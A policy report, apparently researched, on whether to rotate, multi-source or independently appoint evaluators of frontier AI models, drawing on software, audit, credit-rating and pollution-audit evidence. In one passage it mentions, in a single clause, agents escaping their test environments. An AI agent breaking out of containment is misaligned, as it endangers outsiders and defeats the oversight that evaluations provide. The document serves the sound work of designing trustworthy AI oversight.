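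Results on long tasks also depend on limits on time, memory and processing power. An agent may fail because its program ran out of memory, which is weak evidence about the model. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, addressed this in version 4.0 by first running tasks with far more resources than they needed, then choosing limits that did not affect the final scores. An evaluator who moves the tasks to weaker machines would lose that protection.

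Scores can also change noticeably when a different AI model grades the answers or plays the customer. The checks may also be wrong. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking. A buyer who only wants the best agent could therefore have used either version, but the repair could change whether a model triggers a safety rule set at a fixed score.

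### Shared software and guidance

Evaluators can avoid some of these differences by using the same framework. AISI's Inspect is free software for writing and running evaluations. It can send a task to many models and hosts through one interface, so an evaluator can change the host without rewriting the test. It also records each run in a standard log. Epoch AI publishes these logs along with task definitions very close to the code it ran, so a second evaluator can see where two results began to differ.

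Evaluators who share a framework still have to choose which tools, limits and graders to use. In July 2026 the international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers some of those choices. The guidance includes ways to keep the generation and scoring of answers comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute, a member of the network, argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons. Withholding those details makes it harder for a new supplier to take over the most dangerous tests.

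### Six points higher, but why?

Suppose a regulator's first evaluator gives a developer's old model a score of 40%. A year later, a new evaluator using its own environment gives the developer's next model 46%. The model may have improved, or the new tools may have made the tasks easier.

Anchor tasks can separate the two. Both evaluators keep the same set of tasks, but each runs them with its own tools, limits and scoring software. The invented scores below cover only the anchor tasks, where the total rise is also six points.

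| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 44% |
| New model | 41% | 46% |

The new model scores one point higher than the old one in the old environment and two points higher in the new environment. Changing the environment adds four points to the old model's score and five to the new model's. So the environment accounts for four or five of the six points, and the model for one or two. Each share is a range because the new model makes slightly better use of the new tools.

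Three of the four scores are enough for a rough answer. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the regulator can still run the new model in the old environment, which attributes one point of the change to the model and five to the environment. If the old environment is no longer available but the old model is, the regulator can run the old model in the new environment, which attributes two points to the model and four to the environment. The regulator can preserve an environment without the developer's help, but only the developer can keep a closed model available. A contract with a departing evaluator should therefore let the next evaluator keep running the old environment for at least one more round.

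METR did something similar in 2025 when it updated its own tasks. According to a comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR ran those two new models on the old task set to add them to its long-term trend, and retested the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated set. METR was the evaluator throughout. Changing evaluators would also require the two organisations to share tasks, and the outgoing one may not want to give a competitor its best tasks.

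Chance can easily produce differences this small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. In the example, if each evaluator had run the test only once, chance alone might explain the whole six-point rise.

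Repeated runs reduce the problem. If one run of 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 4.2 points. Averaging ten runs on each side cuts that to 1.3 points, which is enough to detect a two-point improvement but not a one-point improvement. With only 100 anchor tasks, an evaluator would need about 50 runs on each side for the same precision. Repetition reduces only the random variation between runs, so the anchor tasks may still be a poor sample of everything else in the two environments.

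Anchor tasks also become less useful over time. Once every model solves them, they can't measure further progress, and by then developers may have trained on leaked copies. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed tasks that had become too easy. An evaluator has to replace some anchors regularly and keep enough old ones to link each version to the next.

### The EU AI Office's six contracts

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has already bought evaluation work from several suppliers. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divided the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk:

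- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider social harms

Contractors on these lots must hold workshops to identify how harm could occur, create tests that stay private to the Commission, and brief it on new developments. The sixth lot covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents across all the risks.

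The tender was worth €9.08 million, and organisations could bid for each lot separately. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists lot values from €1.08 million for the software to €2 million for cyberattacks. The weapons lot, at €1.8 million, went to a group led by the non-profit FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names six organisations in the group and a three-year term, so the listed value comes to about €600,000 a year for all six. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, and the consultancy Technopolis announced that it was working on social harms.

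This arrangement gives the Commission specialists in each subject, but usually only one team for each. As with the British government's IT towers, the cyber team could not easily take over if the weapons team failed. The common software could also become a single point of failure for all five risks.

The private tests could make it easier to change suppliers. If the Commission holds the tests and the records of how they work, it can give them to a different contractor when the term ends. However, part of the weapons work relies on a supplier's existing test. SecureBio, a member of FAR.AI's group, will integrate its own Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework (SecureBio, 2026). The Commission would need the right to keep using that test after SecureBio left. A developer that had already seen the test elsewhere could also have prepared for it.

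The Commission also plans to support a new European evaluation capacity in 2027, because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The action plan requires the new capacity to cover cybersecurity.

### More places to protect

Each additional host, evaluator or test range is another place from which a model or a dangerous task could leak. If each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such leak among five is nearly 10%.

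In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorized users in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Test environments can also endanger outsiders if agents escape from them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

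The security risk of adding a supplier depends on what that supplier holds. A second evaluator using the developer's API adds much less risk than a second copy of the model in escrow or in a government data centre, because the developer can cancel API access within minutes but nobody can recall stolen weights. The risk from sharing sensitive tasks falls somewhere in between. A leak can ruin them as a test, and questions about weapons might help an attacker directly.

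Sharing test sites can limit how many are needed. The European Commission plans a secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence, where organisations would bring their own model access and tools. It intends to adapt existing cyber ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Several evaluation teams could similarly test a model on one well-guarded range, but a fault in that range would affect all their results.

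## Do several evaluators give independent findings?

Evaluators from different organisations tend to miss some of the same faults, so a second evaluation is usually less useful than it seems. How much less depends on what the two evaluations share, such as a grading model, a list of risks or a set of records from the developer. Software engineers, auditors and financial regulators have all often gained less from a second check than they had hoped.

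### Twenty-seven programs

When several checks miss the same fault (a common-cause failure), the reason is easy to spot if the evaluators share a component, such as a cyber range, but harder if they worked separately and made the same mistake.

Some software engineers once hoped to make critical programs safer by having several people write the same program separately and then taking a vote among the versions' outputs. This would work very well if the versions failed independently, because two would almost never be wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

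Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

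Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so these faults did not come from one teacher or one group of friends. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working alone still make mistakes in the same places.

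Supporters of the method blamed the students' casual working habits. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that a NASA experiment with 20 programs had also ruled out independence. They added that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Voting still helped a great deal, since groups of three failed on only about 40 inputs in a million. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one in a million.

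AI evaluators could easily repeat this pattern. Two teams that start from the same published list of dangers share something like a specification, and both could overlook a danger that isn't on the list. OpenAI's four areas for outside assessors could have this effect if every assessor kept to them.

### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Statisticians describe shared mistakes with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when one evaluator's misses reveal nothing about another's and 1 when both always miss the same faults. If each pair among n evaluators has the same correlation, their combined findings are worth this many independent opinions:

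n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%).

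Some of those items were ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong. But people also disagreed with the majority view, and by the same measure panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on Kohli's three main datasets. The models therefore had more in common with each other than people did.

If nine judges are worth two independent votes, the correlation ρ is about 0.44. At that value, three evaluators are worth 1.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3.

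The correlation also determines how often two evaluators both miss a fault. If each misses a share p of all faults, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two evaluators each miss 10% of faults (p), they both miss 1% when their misses are independent and about 5% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.44. At that correlation, adding the second evaluator cuts missed faults by about half instead of by 90%.

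Whether a third evaluator would help depends on why the first two miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, compare two explanations that fit the same correlation. In one, the evaluators share a blind spot and have no chance of finding certain faults. In the other, some faults are harder to find than others, but each new evaluator has some chance of finding any of them. The table shows the share of faults that every evaluator misses.

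| Evaluators | Independent | Some faults are harder | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.20% | 4.65% |
| 9 | Almost none | 0.94% | 4.64% |

Hiring more evaluators keeps helping if the faults are merely hard to find. But if the evaluators share a blind spot, a third evaluator adds almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on replacing whatever causes the blind spot.

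Nobody appears to have measured ρ between real AI evaluation organisations, and the 0.44 figure comes from models that labelled sentences. A developer could measure it by planting known flaws in test models. If two evaluators each missed ten of 100 planted flaws, the expected number missed by both would be one if their misses were independent and about five if ρ were 0.44. Independent evaluators would share five or more misses less than 0.1% of the time, so 100 flaws would be enough to reveal a correlation that strong. Finding out which explanation was right would take at least three evaluators and probably far more flaws.

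### Different developers, similar mistakes

An evaluator that uses an AI model as a grader gains surprisingly little protection against bias by adding graders from other developers, according to Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and their combined judgments were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

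Leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42 in the study, compared with 0.40 among Google's three Gemini models. In this test, a grader from another company was no more independent than another model from the same company. The study doesn't establish why, but developers may train on similar data, or strong models may get the easy cases right and make mistakes only on the hard ones.

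The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was just 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.88 votes to 3.83. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). A weak grader may therefore be more useful for flagging cases than for voting. A person could check the cases where it disagrees with a strong grader.

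Counting graders' votes as separate evidence can also produce false confidence. When Hossain and colleagues did this with ten graders, one system looked significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where a sounder test found no significant difference.

### Grading three kinds of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading how independent an audit is instead of classifying it as independent or not. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents, including audits done by another agent. The scale covers who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could alter the evidence without detection.

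| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, tools and host | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the system can't alter but the company running it can |
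| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs, with an outside witness who would notice later changes |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component in common | Records made on secure hardware, so the company can't fabricate them in the first place |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appointed an auditor who used the audited company's own model to check the agent's account of itself, the audit would score 0. This rule assumes that someone seeking an undeserved good report will attack whichever part is easiest.

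On this scale, METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI would probably score no more than 1. OpenAI supplied the records from its own systems and could have altered them, though there is no sign that it did. Investigators appointed and paid by a regulator could score 3 for control, but they would still score 1 overall if they used the same records. A second team working from those records would have the same weakness.

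Evidence can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a record cut off at a file-size limit. Such a record can pass every check for tampering and still mislead a reader who thinks it is complete. They therefore want auditors to report what each important record covers and what it leaves out.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many faults different arrangements would catch. In their example, an internal team with an AI auditor from the same model family, relying on ordinary logs, reveals 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in those logs. An outside firm with a different model and secure records reveals at least 77.3% of each kind of fault. Both figures come from assumed inputs, not tests. The 5.9%, for example, assumes that 90% of the AI auditor's misses share a cause with the audited agent's, and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible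 values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that nobody should quote such figures as expected detection rates for a real system.

The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade, is safer than averaging them. It overstated protection in 27% of the combinations examined, compared with 92% for the average. But the rule discards useful information. In the paper's model, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 catches more than an outside firm with three 2s, even though the team's overall grade is lower. The paper therefore recommends that auditors publish all three grades.

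### Joint audits in France and Denmark

In a joint audit, two firms examine a company's accounts and sign a single report, for which both are responsible. France has required joint audits since 1966, originally to reduce the risk of fraud and of collusion between an auditor and a company's managers. According to the European Commission, joint audits made up 16% of audits of public-interest entities in the EU and Norway in 2021, and 87% of those joint audits were in France. IFAC's *Joint Audit* notes that Denmark required joint audits for listed companies from 1930 until 2005.

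*Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, found that most studies showed no difference in quality between joint and single audits. One of the two exceptions came from Sweden, where joint audits were voluntary, so the companies that chose them may already have been unusually careful. The other covered only 32 Egyptian companies. Regulators generally thought that joint audits cost 10–15% more, while the companies interviewed put the extra cost at 20–40%.

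By the end of 2010, after Denmark stopped requiring joint audits, 95% of companies had chosen a single audit firm, which suggests that most placed little value on the second auditor. In *Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit*, Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) studied Danish companies from 2002 to 2010 and found that joint audits cost more but abnormal accruals were no lower. The Big Four's dominance also grew after the change, so the old rule may have helped smaller audit firms survive.

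Two firms that share responsibility can each leave the hard work to the other, which economists call free-riding. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, showed in a theoretical model that free-riding can make the evidence from a large firm paired with a small one weaker than the evidence from a single audit. If one careful evaluator misses 10% of faults and two careless ones each miss 40%, the careless pair will both miss 16% of faults, even if their mistakes are independent.

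Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Auditors from a Big Four firm judged whether a company could stay in business, under one of three conditions. Those in a joint audit were the least sceptical, and those who expected a review by their own firm were the most sceptical. The researchers suggested that sharing the blame had made the joint auditors less careful. This single experiment gives some support to the idea that embedded AI evaluators should have colleagues review their findings.

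France tries to prevent free-riding by regulating how the firms divide the work. Its regulator, H2A, presumes that a split is fair if neither firm does more than 60% and always rejects a split of 90/10 or worse. The Danish law had no specific rule on this, according to H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*. The regulator has an interest in blaming Denmark's disappointing results on poor design. But a comparison of France with Italy and Britain found no gain from the French system either, and another study found that more even splits were associated with worse audits, perhaps because they require more coordination.

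The results may understate what two AI evaluators could achieve. Joint auditors divide most of the detailed checking, so for many accounts one firm does the thorough examination and the other reviews its work. If two AI evaluators each ran a full set of tests, both would examine every danger thoroughly, and neither could safely assume that the other had done the work. However, the second evaluation would cost about as much as the first, whereas regulators estimate that a joint audit adds 10–15% to the cost.

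A joint audit may also make auditors more willing to report what they find. Deloitte, one of KLM's two auditors in the Netherlands, told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that the two firms were in a stronger position together when they disagreed with the airline. Deloitte still saw more disadvantages than advantages in joint audits, which makes its account of this benefit more believable. The French regulator at the time made the same argument but had not tested it. Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021), in *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, suggest that findings on audit rules are mixed partly because each rule changes auditors' incentives as well as the competition between them.

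### Choosing the milder opinion

A partner at PwC France warned Dijkgraaf and colleagues that a company with two auditors might "opinion shop" between them. PwC has an interest in opposing compulsory joint audits, because large audit firms stand to lose work under them. But research reported by the American Accounting Association suggests that companies do shop for milder opinions, particularly by switching auditors. Compulsory rotation could make this easier by giving every company a respectable reason to switch.

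AI developers could hide faults even more easily if they could hire two evaluators and publish only the more favourable report. The table shows how often a serious fault would stay hidden from the public if each evaluator missed 10% of faults and reported the rest. With a single evaluator whose report is always published, the figure is 10%.

| Correlation between misses | Both reports published | Only the milder report published |
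|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 15% |

If the developer can choose which report to publish, two evaluators are worse for the public than one, because a fault stays hidden when either of them misses it. Greater independence makes this worse, since the evaluators disagree more often and the developer is more likely to have a favorable report to publish. Requiring developers to hire a second evaluator could therefore leave the public worse off unless they must also publish both reports.

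Joint auditors have to agree on a single report, which could hide a disagreement. But in Spain, joint auditors who disagree must each give their own opinion and the reasons for it in the same report. AI evaluators who share a report could do the same.

### Double credit ratings

The EU applied both multi-sourcing and rotation to credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower or security is to fail to pay. The seller of a security usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it, much as AI developers choose their evaluators. Regulation 462/2013 tightened the rules for structured finance, in which banks bundle loans and sell claims on the repayments. A seller that wants such a product rated must hire at least two agencies from different corporate groups, and each must rate it independently.

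The rotation rule covers only re-securitisations, which are bundles made from pieces of earlier bundles. An agency may rate new re-securitisations based on a particular bank's assets for no more than four years. It must then stop for as long as its contract lasted, up to four years. The rule does not apply if at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of the existing re-securitisations based on that bank's assets. EU lawmakers therefore accepted a wide choice of suppliers as a substitute for rotation.

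The rule has produced little evidence about whether rotation works, because sales of re-securitisations had collapsed after the financial crisis and the EU banned most new ones from 2019.

The crisis itself is better evidence about double ratings. Many American mortgage securities had top ratings from two agencies when house prices fell, and the agencies then had to downgrade huge numbers of them. The agencies had separate staff and models, but they had all badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in prices, so a second rating did little to protect investors from that error.

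EU law also addresses shopping for ratings by requiring agencies to disclose which products they have looked at for a preliminary rating, even if the seller then hires another agency. Investors can therefore see when a seller has approached an agency and not used it. AI evaluators could similarly publish a list of the models they have tested or begun to test, if their confidentiality agreements allowed it.

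### Which differences matter most

Evidence from the developer is the most important thing that evaluators of a closed model share. If the checkpoint they test does not show a danger that the released model has, every evaluator will miss it, however much their staff, funders and nationalities differ.

The choice of risks and tasks is probably the most important thing evaluators can change for themselves. The students' programs and the mortgage ratings failed together largely because people working separately made the same mistaken assumptions. Two evaluators should therefore decide what to test before they see each other's plans, and at least one should be free to go beyond the developer's list.

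Using different graders can reduce the share of dangers that two teams both miss. Suppose that each team misses about 5% of dangers for reasons of its own, and that its grading model fails to recognise another 5%. If the teams use the same grader and it fails on the same cases for both, both will miss 5.3% of dangers. If they use leading models from different developers, with the correlation of 0.42 that Hossain and colleagues measured, both will miss 2.8%. At the correlation of 0.07 between a leading and a small model, both would miss 1.3%, but a small model would probably miss far more than 5% by itself. Human graders, or a simple program where the task allows it, may be a better way to get that much independence.

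Sharing anchor tasks or software can make evaluators' results easier to compare but their findings less independent, because a fault in what they share could mislead every evaluator. A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to share a small set of anchor tasks and design the rest of their tests separately.

Separate funding matters more for reporting a danger than for finding it. If two evaluators publish their own reports, only one has to be willing to reveal an unwelcome result. But even if they use different methods, both may keep quiet if the same developer can end their access.

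## Would changing who appoints and pays the evaluator do more?

Changing who appoints and pays the evaluator would probably do more than rotation or multi-sourcing, provided the evaluator also had a right to test the model. Under rotation and multi-sourcing, the developer usually still chooses the next evaluator. When researchers stopped factories in the Indian state of Gujarat from choosing their pollution auditors and paying them directly, the auditors became far more honest and the factories polluted less. Later reforms to municipal audits in Italy and company audits in South Korea had more mixed results.

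### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each of the smaller plants chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. A rotation rule already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The system still worked badly. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (about $210–320), although a thorough one cost 20,000–40,000. At the lower prices, some auditors probably never took the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because accurate reports weren't profitable.

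In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random every year and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, nearly twice the average fee under the old system. Technical staff from other institutions repeated a random fifth of the auditors' visits, typically within a week. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate third of auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

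Under the old system, suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. For suspended particles such as soot, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the independent repeat measurements. Under the reformed system, the shares were 39% and 14%, so the auditors still understated some readings, but much less often. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports that auditors became 80% less likely to submit a false reading.

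About six months after the last audits, independent teams measured pollution at both groups of plants. Emissions were 28% lower under the reformed system, according to J-PAL, mainly because the worst polluters had improved. One measure of organic waste in water fell by half. This is much better evidence than the accruals that researchers use to judge company audits, because the teams measured the harm directly and plants were assigned to the reform at random.

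### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got random appointment, central payment and repeat checks together. The higher fee alone might have helped by covering the cost of real measurements. The bonuses began in the second year, after auditors had already had a year to learn that the checks were real. The yearly draw probably also gave many plants a new auditor, so the reform included some rotation. Separating these effects would have required groups of plants that received only some of the changes.

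The parts may also work better together. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no checks could take the money and skip the work. Duflo and colleagues argue that random appointment reduces the reward for cheating, so the regulator can keep auditors honest with smaller incentives. Rechecking a fifth of visits was also a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because an auditor who falsified all three visits to one plant had about a 49% chance of a repeat check on at least one of them (1 − 0.8³). For an auditor who did this at five plants, the chance was about 96%.

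Duflo and colleagues estimated that the repeat checks cost $180 per plant each year, about a fifth of the auditor's fee. A second organisation could similarly rerun a random sample of an AI evaluator's tests, which would cost far less than a full second evaluation. But the developer would have to keep the same checkpoint available, and a repeat check can confirm a test score much more easily than a judgement about how dangerous the model is.

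In a separate part of the experiment, the regulator sent extra inspectors to half of a larger sample of plants. Inspections more than doubled, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year, and so did legal notices, but costly penalties barely increased. In preliminary results, pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated fall was about half that from the audit reform, but too imprecise to rule out that the two effects were equal. Still, these results suggest that an additional check achieves little if nobody acts on what it finds, which would also be true of an honest report on an AI model.

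### When only the appointment changes

Italy came closer to testing the effect of appointment alone. In 2011 it stopped letting mayors choose their municipalities' auditors and began assigning auditors at random. Municipalities switched at different times, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared those that had switched with those that had not. It found that after switching, municipalities ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mostly because they raised more tax.

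The effects were largest where the mayor had been most likely to influence the auditor, as one would expect if independence caused them. They were also larger where the auditor had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off between bias and information, since an auditor drawn at random might know less than one the mayor would have picked. This matters in AI evaluation, where a random draw among all evaluators could assign a biology specialist to a cyberattack test.

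South Korea's system combines third-party appointment with rotation. A listed company may choose its own auditor for six years, but the financial regulator then appoints one for the next three. Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System After New External Audit Act* reports that companies complain the system takes more time and money without assuring better audits.

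Studies of the Korean system disagree. Kim and Kim found that the system was associated with more reliable accounts, and *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, which compared companies inside and outside the system, also found an improvement. But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the system's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average and rose only at companies whose previous auditor had served for six years or more. One plausible reason is that changing auditors always loses knowledge, and the loss is worthwhile only when the old relationship has become too close.

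Before this system, Korean regulators sometimes appointed auditors for selected companies. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (2021) found that those companies' audits were no better in the years when the regulator chose the auditor. Third-party appointment therefore does not guarantee better work. Gujarat added repeat checks and extra pay for accuracy, which may explain some of the difference in results.

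### Proposals for AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at about $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

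A developer that disliked a report could not cut the pay of the evaluator who wrote it, but it could leave a voluntary fund. If one member spent $100 billion and two others spent $50 billion each, the first would supply half the money, and the administrator might hesitate to upset it. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That would start the fund quickly but give developers influence over its rules. A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving, but it would need a law.

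Brundage and colleagues list such levies among several alternatives to payment by the developer, along with pools run by regulators and payments from insurers or from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't yet recommend any, because there is little evidence on which works. They see promise in insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover, and a catastrophe caused by AI could far exceed any policy. Koivula and Tlaie likewise think that insurance would need strong liability laws behind it.

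Public bodies could also arrange evaluators' access. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes negotiate with developers on evaluators' behalf, or that governments require developers to share models with named evaluators. A public broker would see the contracts and could refuse bad terms, such as broad redaction rights. But developers could still refuse access if the broker can only negotiate. The EU's power under Article 92 goes further because the Commission can appoint evaluators and developers face fines for refusing them access.

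Governments may struggle to do this well. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that bureaucratic inertia can slow the growth of expertise in new fields, and that spending cuts could turn a government institute into a single point of failure. A regulator that doesn't understand the tests may choose the evaluator with the most polished application. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. It might recruit specialists more easily than a ministry, but it would draw on the same small group of people.

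A government can also choose evaluators for political reasons. It might prefer lenient evaluators if it wants to attract AI companies, or a hostile one if it is in a dispute with a developer. The Italian results need some care here too, because Vannutelli judged the municipalities partly by the national government's own financial objectives.

A random draw limits this kind of favouritism. According to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), software has randomly assigned Gujarat's environmental auditors since 2015, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose, and India's 2025 national rules also require random assignment. Somebody still decides which auditors qualify for the draw. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps on authority and transparency in the national rules could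 undermine the auditors' credibility.

### What happens to an evaluator who reports bad news?

The table compares how far each arrangement would reduce an evaluator's fear of losing future work or access.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the evaluator's next job | How the developer could still punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer appoints and pays | Developer | End the relationship |
| Rotation added | Developer, once the evaluator may return | Never invite it back |
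| Multi-sourcing added | Developer | Give its share to a milder evaluator |
| Common fund appoints and pays | Fund | Refuse it the model, or leave the fund |
| Regulator appoints, with guaranteed pay and enforceable access | Regulator | Cooperate slowly, go to court or lobby for another evaluator |

Rotation reduces what an evaluator can lose from one developer, as the rent model showed, but the developer still picks the successor. Suppose four evaluators are equally good at finding faults, but two report 90% of what they find and the other two report 50%. A developer that wants mild reports can obey a rotation rule by alternating between the two lenient evaluators, so the public learns of half the faults found. If the evaluator were drawn at random, the public would learn of 70% on average. Strict evaluators would also keep getting work, and lenient ones would gain nothing by staying lenient.

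Gujarat's old system suggests that this problem is real, because limiting auditors to three years at a plant did not make their audits honest. An auditor who reached the limit still needed work from other plants, and a reputation for strictness would have discouraged those plants from hiring it. The regulator may also have enforced the limit poorly, since around three in ten plants in the experiment submitted no audit and many of them went unpunished.

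Multi-sourcing does little to protect an evaluator who reports a danger, even if every report is published. If the other evaluators don't report it, the developer can easily identify which one to drop.

Unlike rotation and multi-sourcing, third-party appointment can help even when only one organisation can do a test, which may be true of METR's work on the automation of AI research. A regulator would have nobody else to appoint, but a guaranteed budget and an enforceable right to access the model would let METR publish an unwelcome finding without risking its next evaluation. The access right matters more than the budget because METR takes no fee.

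### Could an evaluator grow too close to the regulator?

Third-party appointment creates a long relationship between the evaluator and whoever appoints it. An evaluator that relies on one fund or regulator for most of its work may avoid findings that would embarrass that body, such as that a model the regulator accepted last year was dangerous. The evaluator may also deal with the same people at the developer for years and come to trust them too much, even though they no longer control its pay.

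A term limit could address both problems, and it would be less open to abuse because the developer could not choose the successor. This is why Koivula and Tlaie want rotation as well as a common fund. The Korean finding that a regulator's choice of auditor helped only after six years or more with the same auditor also suggests that the two measures complement each other.

A yearly random draw limits tenure without a separate rule. If four evaluators are equally likely to be drawn each year, the current one has a 25% chance of staying and serves an average of 1.3 years in a row. That leaves little time to learn a developer's systems. Drawing an evaluator for several years at a time would preserve more knowledge, and the developer still couldn't choose the next one.

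## How could a rotation or multi-supplier rule for AI evaluation be built?

A workable rule would probably cover evaluators and their tools but not the closed model, measure terms in years, and let someone other than the developer grant exceptions. Most of these parts already exist in EU laws on auditors, banks' technology suppliers and cloud services, and in California's rules for checking greenhouse gas reports.

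### Which suppliers to cover

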